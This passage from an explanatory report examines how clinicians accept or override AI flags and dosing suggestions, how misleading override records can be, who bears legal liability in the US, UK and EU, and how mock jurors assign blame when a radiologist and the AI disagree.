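Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned from later results that the program was usually right, or because they had stopped checking it so carefully. Neither the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot (10.1% before the program arrived and 10.3% after) nor patients' death rates changed much, but a simple comparison of two periods can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

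Radiologists also differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected about half the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers could see how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the program's image of the suspected clot before signing the report:

| How often the radiologist inspected the image | Flags accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% of flags | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
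| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who rarely looked at the program's evidence rejected as many of its flags as those who looked most often. The first group may have been ignoring the program and the second group checking it closely. If so, a hospital that tracked only the override rate couldn't tell careless radiologists from careful ones.

Dosing records contain a similar clue about why people override. In the Graz study of GlucoTab, nurses changed mealtime doses much more often than long-acting ones. A nurse at the bedside can often see whether a patient is about to eat, which matters much more for the mealtime dose. The nurses may therefore have been overriding the system where they had extra information, as they should, but the difference in rates doesn't prove this or show that the changed doses were better.

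### Why override records mislead

To judge an override, we need to know what would have happened without it. Comparing outcomes after overridden and accepted doses can make overriding look dangerous if nurses override more often for patients already at higher risk. Suppose nurses on a ward change 100 of 1,000 suggested insulin doses, mostly for patients who are vomiting or eating little. Eight of those 100 patients (8%) have low blood sugar afterwards, compared with 18 of the 900 (2%) whose doses the nurses accepted.

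But these patients were already at higher risk. If the original doses would have caused 15 episodes among them, the nurses prevented seven, but if those doses would have caused only five, the nurses caused three more. The ward's records would be the same either way. The same problem can make a system look better than it is if clinicians take over the sicker or more unusual patients, as may have happened with the San Francisco insulin algorithm.

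A later test can sometimes show whether the radiologist or the program was right about a scan, but clinicians order those tests only for some patients. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan for a lung clot had AI assistance, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Among the rescanned patients whose radiologist had rejected a flag from the program, both the radiologist and the program found a clot on the second scan in 30.8% of cases, and neither found one in 65.4%. Those percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, eight of whom had a clot.

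The repeat scans don't establish that three in ten rejected flags were correct, because doctors probably rescanned the patients who stayed ill or got worse, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan. The opposite kind of override, where only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, is just as hard to judge. In those cases, neither the radiologist nor the program found a clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been mistaken, or treatment may have worked. It is also unclear how many of the rejected safety-net alerts in PRAIM were correct.

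Differences in case difficulty can also distort the results when researchers know the right answers. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians using AI were much less accurate on cases where the AI was wrong, but on those cases they did about as well as clinicians working without AI. According to the paper, those cases may have been harder. If so, the AI's advice wouldn't account for the whole drop in accuracy.

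Hospitals could have a panel reread a random sample of accepted and rejected flags without knowing which were which. This would not depend on which patients happened to have another test, although the panel may miss the same faint signs as the first radiologist. Radiologists also differ widely in how often they reject flags, so researchers could compare outcomes between the patients of those who reject many and those who reject few. If patients are assigned to radiologists more or less by chance, the two groups should be similar, and a difference in their outcomes would be some evidence of the effect of overriding. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan an analysis of this kind. They will have to account for the possibility that radiologists who reject more flags also differ in other skills that might affect outcomes.

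### Should the AI decide alone?

If human review often makes a good system's answers worse, it may be better to skip the review. Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental results to work out who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The AI would make an estimate first, and that estimate would determine whether the case went to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the estimate.

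The best arrangement depended on how costly a missed finding was. If a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss cost far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's estimate. The arrangement that made the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read everything alone. The AI did best alone when its estimate strongly indicated that the finding was absent, and radiologists did better than the AI when its estimate was uncertain.

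This is a good argument against showing every clinician every output, but a weaker one for removing people from the decision. The calculation dealt with one finding at a time, and a patient with no airspace opacity may still have a broken rib. It also assumed that radiologists would read as they had in the experiment. If they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases, they might start to expect disease in all the others.

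The usual argument for human review is that people catch rare, gross errors. A nurse who makes many insulin doses slightly worse may still do more good than harm if she stops the one dose that is ten times too high. Suppose a system suggests 10,000 doses, of which 10 are dangerous errors that would each do 100 units of harm. A reviewer catches 9 of them, which prevents 900 units of harm. She also makes 200 good doses slightly worse, which adds 1 unit of harm each. She has worsened more doses than she improved, but she has prevented a net 700 units of harm.

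If only one dose in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, the reviewer would prevent 90 units of harm on average and still cause 200. The value of review therefore depends on how often gross errors happen, which most experiments are far too small to measure. If a system made a gross error in one case per 1,000, a test on 324 patients would have about a 72% chance of containing none. Such a test could show that human review lowers average accuracy without including any of the gross errors that review is mainly meant to catch.

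People also don't catch every serious error. After the experiment with deliberately biased pneumonia models, the researchers wrote that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Those models gave plausible wrong answers, which are much harder to notice than a tenfold overdose. But the errors people notice most easily are often also the easiest for a simple program to block. A fixed maximum dose would stop many tenfold errors without letting anyone make small changes for the worse.

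Human review is therefore most valuable where the reviewer has information that neither the system nor a fixed limit can use, such as an uneaten meal or a symptom that doesn't fit the scan. The case for letting AI decide alone is strongest for scans it confidently rates as normal, provided radiologists reread a random sample. Even then, false alarms could rise, as they did in the Spanish screening trial. A hospital would therefore need to test the whole arrangement on its own patients before relying on a calculation from an experiment.

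## Who is legally liable when a clinician follows or overrides the system?

In the United States, physicians are liable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, as AJMC (2026) notes in a guide to AI in radiology. An injured patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the manufacturer. But courts have decided very few cases about AI in healthcare, so lawyers mostly predict outcomes from older rules about careless doctors and faulty products.

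### Claims against the clinician

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured them as a result. The duty is rarely disputed once treatment has begun, but the other two points often are.

Suppose a system fails to flag a bleed on a head scan and the radiologist misses it too. To succeed in a claim against the radiologist, the patient must show that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and that treatment would then have prevented at least some of the harm. The claim fails if the bleed was too faint for most competent radiologists to see, or too large for treatment to have helped. The missing flag is a poor defence, because such products usually come labelled with instructions for radiologists to read the full images themselves.

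If a software flaw sets an insulin dose too high, but the dose looks normal, the nurse who injects it probably isn't negligent. The patient would then have to claim against the hospital or the manufacturer.

### Claims against the hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Most US hospital nurses are employees, but many doctors are independent contractors. The hospital may not be liable for a contractor's mistake unless it presented the doctor to patients as its own. Vicarious liability also requires that someone was negligent, so it wouldn't help the patient in the insulin example.

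The patient could instead argue that the hospital itself was careless. US hospitals must check doctors' competence before letting them practise and again every few years. A court could extend that duty to software, requiring hospitals to check a system's error record before buying it and to keep checking afterwards. A hospital that kept an old mammogram cut-off after its new machines had changed the scores might then be liable for the cancers missed as a result. Courts are much less likely to make hospitals supervise every output.

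The closest precedents concern ordinary medical devices. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital automatically liable for badly designed jaw implants that a doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants, but thought such a duty would be unwise if it were expensive and merely repeated the FDA's work. This objection is weaker for scan-reading software, because the software's accuracy can vary between hospitals' machines and no national regulator can test it on all of them. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2024) goes further and proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises.

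### Claims against the manufacturer

A US manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The defect can lie in how the company designed or made the product, or in what it told users. The glucose sensors that Abbott traced to one faulty production line might have a manufacturing defect. The Omnipod calculator that could drop a decimal point might have a design defect. A mammography program sold without a warning that it scores images from one make of machine lower might have a warning defect.

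Courts have been reluctant to treat software sold on its own as a product, especially when it only gives information or advice, according to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an article by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises companies. This is partly because the clinician makes the final decision, which makes sense for GlucoTab but much less for a pump that delivers insulin automatically.

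Some judges may be becoming more willing to allow product liability claims over software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app her son had used before his suicide. But this was an early ruling by one trial judge in a case unrelated to medicine, and the parties later agreed to settle.

Even if software counts as a product, the learned intermediary doctrine can protect its maker. Under this doctrine, a company that sells a prescription drug or device usually has to warn only the doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to know. Suppose a manufacturer tells radiologists that its program misses more cancers on scans from a particular machine. If a radiologist ignores the warning and misses one of those cancers, the patient would have trouble suing the manufacturer for failing to warn her. The doctrine doesn't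 protect a company whose warning was inadequate, and it generally doesn't stop a claim that the design was defective.

The doctrine assumes that doctors can act on the warning. A doctor told that a drug damages the kidneys can avoid it in patients with kidney disease. But if the label on a scan-reading system says only that accuracy "may vary", the radiologist can't tell which of its readings to distrust. The assumption also holds less well for a closed-loop pump, because the doctor reads the warning when prescribing the pump but isn't there when it delivers a dose.

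Federal law blocks some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. They can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed claims over a device cleared under the lighter 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so their makers don't have this protection. The MiniMed 780G pump, which can dose patients without anyone signing off, went through premarket approval. Patients it injures may therefore find it harder to sue the manufacturer than patients injured by a program that only flags scans.

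### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Price, Gerke and Cohen, three American health-law scholars, worked out the likely results for physicians in *JAMA* in 2019. They considered whether the system's advice was right and whether the physician followed it, but also whether the advice matched the treatment that doctors would normally give:

| | The system advised the usual treatment | The system advised an unusual treatment |
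|---|---|---|
| Right, and the physician followed it | No injury | No injury |
| Right, but the physician overrode it | Injury; probably liable | Injury; probably not liable |
| Wrong, and the physician followed it | Injury; probably not liable | Injury; probably liable |
| Wrong, but the physician overrode it | No injury | No injury |

In the four cases with an injury, the physician is liable only when the treatment given was unusual, regardless of what the system advised.

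Suppose doctors normally start warfarin at 5 mg a day, and a system recommends 2 mg for a particular patient. If the system is right and the doctor gives 5 mg anyway, the patient may bleed, but the doctor takes almost no legal risk because she did what a competent colleague would have done. If the system is wrong and the doctor gives 2 mg, the patient may have a stroke caused by a clot, and the doctor takes a legal risk because she has to explain why she gave less than half the usual dose.

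A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would therefore use the system to confirm what she already planned to do. This would still catch some errors, such as a mistyped dose, but patients would lose most of the benefit when the system is better than usual practice. Real cases are also less clear-cut than those in the table, because each side can call experts who disagree about what the usual treatment is.

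The scheme fits scans less neatly than doses, because there is no usual answer to whether a scan shows a bleed. A competent radiologist reports a bleed she can see, so a correct flag normally points towards standard care. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag falls in the left-hand column and is probably liable. The patient's lawyer could also use the flag as evidence that the bleed was visible, although software may sometimes detect signs that people can't see. Overriding a correct flag is therefore legally riskier than overriding a correct but unusual dose.

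Some potential jurors are more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual AI advice than the table suggests. But a judge can end a case before a jury hears it if the doctor clearly met the standard of care.

### When using the system becomes standard care

These results would change if following such systems became normal practice. Doctors who followed wrong advice would probably benefit first. US courts usually accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors would give. So once a reasonable number of specialists trusted a particular warfarin program, a doctor who gave an unusual dose on its advice could call some of them as witnesses.

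Doctors who reject correct advice would probably lose their protection more slowly, because the same minority rule would protect those who kept to the old practice, at least until hardly anyone else did. There might therefore be a long period when a doctor could either follow or ignore the system without being liable. Even after that, no doctor could defend a tenfold insulin overdose by saying that the software had proposed it.

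*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. Courts have occasionally reached similar results with older technology. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a woman of about 30 a simple pressure test for glaucoma. Eye doctors didn't normally test people under 40 because the disease was rare at that age, but the court decided they should have given the test anyway because it was cheap and harmless.

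*Helling* is famous partly because courts have seldom followed it. An AI reading, unlike a pressure test, can also cause harm, for example by sending healthy women for biopsies. *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990) may be a more realistic precedent. A patient suffered brain damage during surgery, and the jury found the hospital negligent for not having a device that monitors carbon dioxide in the breath. The District of Columbia's appeal court upheld the verdict. Not every hospital had these monitors yet, but enough did for an expert to say that a reasonable teaching hospital would have bought them. A similar claim over mammography software would probably need evidence that comparable hospitals were already using it.

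### What the existing cases show

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, looked for court decisions about injuries caused by software. There were so few about medical AI that they included older kinds of software and cases from outside healthcare. They searched judicial opinions and, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2024), also news reports, legal newsletters, scholarly articles and jury verdicts. Of the 803 cases they reviewed, 51 had decisions about software errors and physical injury, and only some of those concerned patients.

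The healthcare cases fell into three groups. In the first, software for managing care or resources had failed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs claimed that a badly designed screen in a drug-management program led physicians to think they had scheduled treatment when they hadn't, and the court upheld their claim. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the complaint was that the hospital hadn't updated the software on a surgical microscope. Plaintiffs in such cases could sue for ordinary negligence without meeting the special rules for malpractice.

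In the second group, clinicians had relied on software when making a decision about care, as they do with most dosing and scan-reading systems. In the third, software built into a device had malfunctioned or someone had set it up wrongly. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, for example, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error reprogramming an infusion pump. The defendants were physicians, a technician and a clinic.

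A patient who sues a developer usually has to do more than show that the software gave a wrong answer. Mello and Guha found that claims often failed because the plaintiffs couldn't identify a specific design flaw. Most states also require a plaintiff to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. For the warfarin equation, an expert could point to a missing gene variant and write a better equation. For a neural network that missed a tumour, nobody may be able to say which of its weights was wrong. The expert might instead have to argue for a lower cut-off for flagging scans or more varied training scans, and show that the change would have led the software to flag this patient's tumour.

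A patient who sues a physician for following or overriding the software has to prove that the decision was unreasonable. This is hard when the software's accuracy varies between groups of patients. If a program is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time for people with a rare condition, a physician who trusts it for one of those patients is negligent only if she should have known it was less accurate for them.

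In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello says she thinks a poor, opaque model may be less likely to produce a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque one caused the harm. She also expects systems with a person in the loop to create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, since the error may come from how the person used the system. If she is right, a hospital that chose systems to avoid lawsuits could choose worse ones.

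The 51 decisions don't show how often software harms patients or how often patients receive compensation. Most claims settle, and settlements seldom leave a published opinion. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor, as saying that courts around the United States are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The medical cases are too few and too mixed to support that claim, though it may be true of AI in general.

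### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* is the best-known of the medical cases and the most often misreported. Justia reproduces the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion of May 2023. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died the previous December from an inherited heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone else had it.

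The clinic used a screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. Its employees typed them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" using fixed rules developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota. Nobody at HeartWise reviewed the report as a doctor would. The measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound came back as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he didn't believe HeartWise had received the ultrasound images, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died.

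The same doctor had read Sampson's electrocardiogram himself and called it normal, although a cardiologist later testified for the family that the recording was too poor to interpret. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him he was healthy. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

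His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge decided everything for the defendants without a trial. The Supreme Court agreed with only part of that:

| Claim | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Judgment for HeartWise upheld |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived |
| Fraud by the clinic | Judgment for the clinic upheld |

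The court had several reasons for ruling in favour of the developer, HeartWise, but news reports and law firms usually mention only the first line of this table. Bettelheim, for example, writes that HeartWise wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence was important. It required HeartWise to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the clinic kept the final say over patients' care. The court accepted that a serious mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. But Alicia Sampson's complaint was about failures to diagnose her husband, interpret his tests and send him to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' jobs. She hadn't alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its rules were inaccurate.

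She had no evidence of such mistakes either. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was built for people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he wasn't criticising HeartWise. On appeal she argued that the programme was badly designed, but she hadn't said so in her complaint and her experts hadn't testified to it. The errors she described were also errors of medical care, which Alabama covers under a separate law that both sides agreed didn't apply to HeartWise.

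The court's decision suggests that a well-drafted licence can limit the duties a developer owes to people who never signed it. The court didn't decide that a developer can always avoid negligence claims by leaving the last decision to a doctor. A patient who could use expert evidence to show how the rules themselves were wrong would have a much stronger case.

The fraud claim against HeartWise concerned its statements to the public. One of its brochures promised an assessment that "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before he booked. The court thought a jury could find that the website had helped persuade him. It didn't decide whether HeartWise's statements were false or had caused his death, because the company hadn't raised those points in time. One judge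 dissented on this claim, noting that Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because he had seen its sign and brochure only after arriving for his appointment.

The negligence claims against the doctors were reinstated only because the doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. Mello and Guha say these claims could go to trial because the doctors allegedly should have questioned the software's output or reached the right answer themselves. That is a fair account of the dispute, but the Supreme Court expressed no view on it, so *Sampson* doesn't establish whether a doctor is negligent for accepting a wrong "normal" result from the software.

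The case is also a weak guide to machine learning, because the software compared measurements with fixed limits that anyone could have read. But Mello and Guha found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so lawyers will probably cite this one in cases about neural networks.

### The United Kingdom

English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the clinician did, a test from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), that body's opinion has also had to withstand logical analysis. If some careful radiologists recall every woman the software flags and others recall only those they find suspicious themselves, both groups could meet the standard. But if experts said they always accepted the software's answer without knowing how accurate it was on their patients,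 a court might find their opinion illogical.

The courts don't lower the standard of care for beginners. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal judged a junior doctor by what his post required, and found that he had met that standard by asking a senior colleague to check his work. This rule could be hard on inexperienced scan readers, who are often the most easily misled by wrong AI output. It is unsettled whether asking a program to check would count in the same way.

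Proving causation can be especially difficult after a missed cancer. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment. In England, if a radiologist carelessly dismisses the system's correct flag, the patient may therefore get nothing for the lower chance of a cure unless that chance was above 50% to begin with. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

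NHS doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because the hospital trust is liable for its staff and NHS Resolution, a public body, handles the claims. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article by Sokol (2026), who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. He also says that the General Medical Council, which can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise, has received referrals about misuse of AI. A doctor can therefore face serious consequences even if someone else pays the damages. Sokol advises clinicians to record a reason for accepting or rejecting the output beyond the fact that the system produced it.

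A patient who wants to sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness has to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It covers injuries from defective products, which are those less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. But it defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and doesn't mention software. In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers* (1996), a case about a faulty tax program, one appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not. His remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and it concerned a different statute.

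The distinction makes less sense now that hospitals download programs or run them over the internet. An insulin pump is clearly a product, and its software is part of it, so a patient harmed by its algorithm could sue under the Act. A patient whose cancer was missed by a program running on the developer's servers might have to prove negligence instead, which means showing what the developer should have done differently. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began a review of the Act in 2025.

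### The European Union

The UK has left open whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software as a product, including AI systems, whether it comes in a device, as a download or as an online service. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. For some years, two patients harmed by similar programs could therefore have different rights depending on when each program went on the market.

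Patients still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways. For example, if a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The patient might ask for test results on the kind of scanner used, or for records of earlier complaints.

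A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the defect is established and such defects typically cause that kind of injury, the court must also presume causation. If the technology is so complex that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving defect or causation, the patient need only show that what they cannot prove is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

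If a woman's cancer appears a year after a program scored her mammogram as low-risk, in the United States she might have to identify a specific design flaw in the program's neural network. Under the new directive, she could ask for the developer's data on similar tumours. If the data showed that the program missed them far more often on her hospital's machines, a court might presume whatever else she had to prove. But a missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a defect, because people can't reasonably expect any program to find every cancer.

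Manufacturers also remain responsible for what they control after the sale. Under the old directive, a company could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from the company's own update or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A hospital that substantially modified a program, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans, could become liable as a manufacturer.

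The directive doesn't cover careless doctors, or hospitals that simply use a faulty system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient suing a hospital for choosing a bad cut-off must therefore rely on national law.

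National laws vary. French public hospitals, for instance, can be liable for defective equipment even if they weren't at fault. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in 2011, in a case about a boy burned by a heated mattress during an operation. Countries can also choose whether to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

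Each member state must write the new directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private manufacturer. National judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they might not be able to read a statute limited to physical goods as covering software.

### How contracts shift the cost

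A contract between a developer and a hospital can change who ends up paying, usually through an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals for misuse or poor installation. However, developers may try to pass the risk to hospitals through disclaimers, and Mello advises hospitals to negotiate terms that avoid this.

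Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay $1 million after a software fault led a radiologist to miss a bleed. If the developer has agreed to indemnify the hospital in full, the hospital can recover the whole amount. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's licence fee of $100,000, the hospital must pay the remaining $900,000. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, it may have to pay even when the patient sues only the developer.

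An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gave it can pay. A start-up with one product could go bankrupt after a few large claims, so Mello and Guha recommend that contracts set a minimum level of insurance. They also want developers to tell hospitals what input data a model requires, how they validated the model, and how to audit its performance. Without this information, a hospital may agree to pay for errors it cannot detect.

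Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals could negotiate favorable terms because many developers were competing for contracts and patient data. That was probably truer of large hospital systems than of small clinics. Individual doctors normally don't take part in these negotiations and may not know what the contract says. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants hospitals to be responsible for errors when they make doctors use a particular system.

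Some developers voluntarily accept liability. Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. This may reassure buyers that the company trusts its own accuracy figures. Developers can accept liability more easily for a system that works alone, because if it only advised doctors, they would also be insuring the doctors' mistakes.

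In Europe, developers can move costs to hospitals in this way but can't contract out of their liability to patients. The EU directive bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting that liability by contract, and the UK's 1987 Act has a similar rule. A British or European developer with a licence like HeartWise's could still face a product liability claim if its software counts as a product.

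## How do jurors assign blame when the clinician and the AI disagree?

In experiments, people acting as jurors blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed if AI had flagged it. They blame her less if she had read the scan before seeing the flag. Researchers rely on mock jurors because most malpractice claims settle privately and courts have tried very few cases about medical AI.

Jurors' views matter even when a claim settles, because both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury to do. Suppose a jury would award $1 million if it found the radiologist negligent. If the chance of a negligence finding is 50%, the claim is worth about $500,000 before legal costs, and if the chance rises to 73%, the value rises to about $730,000.

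### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system at her hospital recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less blame.

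Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They also included 248 German physicians because German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert where American courts use a jury.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
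|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups thought worst of the doctor who rejected the standard dose and gave five times as much. When the AI recommended the unusual dose of 4,500 mg, lawyers would expect a doctor who kept to the usual 900 mg to be legally safer than one who followed the advice, but the Americans in 2020 rated her slightly lower. In the later groups, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Jurors may therefore not punish a doctor for following unusual AI advice, and they don't seem to give her much credit for keeping to standard care against it.

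Because the treatment always did harm, the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever she rejected it. Participants may therefore have been reacting more to the AI being right than to the doctor's decision to ignore it. They also gave ratings, not verdicts, so a score of 4.55 doesn't show how many of them would have made the doctor pay.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

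A team led by Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, asked for verdicts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether she was liable. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. For the brain bleed, the results included these:

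| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the bleed case, 56% of jurors blamed the radiologist when no AI was used, and 50% did when the AI missed the bleed too. That difference could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether a radiologist gains any protection when the AI makes the same mistake. When the AI had flagged the bleed, the share who blamed her was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed.

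Some of that extra blame is reasonable, because a flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But the strength of that reason depends on the flag's predictive value, and jurors who don't know that value may assume the AI is nearly always right. Bernstein thinks people tend to believe that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

Jurors also see only the override that went wrong. The hypothetical radiologist in the earlier example correctly dismissed about 523 false flags for every 45 bleeds she missed, so 92% of her dismissals were right. None of those 523 patients has a reason to sue, so the jury hears about one of the other 45, already knowing the outcome.

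### Telling jurors the error rate

Error rates can give jurors some of this missing context. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that presenting these rates reduced people's tendency to judge radiologists more harshly when the AI had disagreed. Bernstein attributes this to people having more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts AI once they know it makes mistakes.

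That can't be the whole explanation, because telling participants the AI's error rate also reduced blame when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Participants in that group learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that do show the disease. If the rate was low, they may have decided it was reasonable to trust the AI's all-clear, or that the bleed must have been hard to see.

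A false omission rate can be very low even if the software misses many cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 women screened, the software missed 12 of 60 cancers, and those 12 were among about 9,800 women it did not flag. The radiologist's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the software's all-clears are wrong only about once in 800 cases, and the patient's lawyer could truthfully reply that it misses one cancer in five.

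Lawyers could choose figures in the same way after a radiologist rejected a correct flag. The patient's lawyer could point out that the software leaves 98.5% of healthy women unflagged, and the radiologist's lawyer could point out that about three in four of its flags are false. A jury would need to hear both kinds of figure, preferably measured on patients like the one in the case.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

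The Brown team then tested whether the radiologist's behaviour affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the brain scan, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

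In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, she read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so. The difference is about 22 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The lower figure is close to the 56% who blamed the radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan first may remove most of the extra blame. (This comparison is only rough, because the two experiments had different participants.)

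AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist who read the scan once had rejected the AI's flag, so deference doesn't fit. Jurors may think that someone who looked twice took more care.

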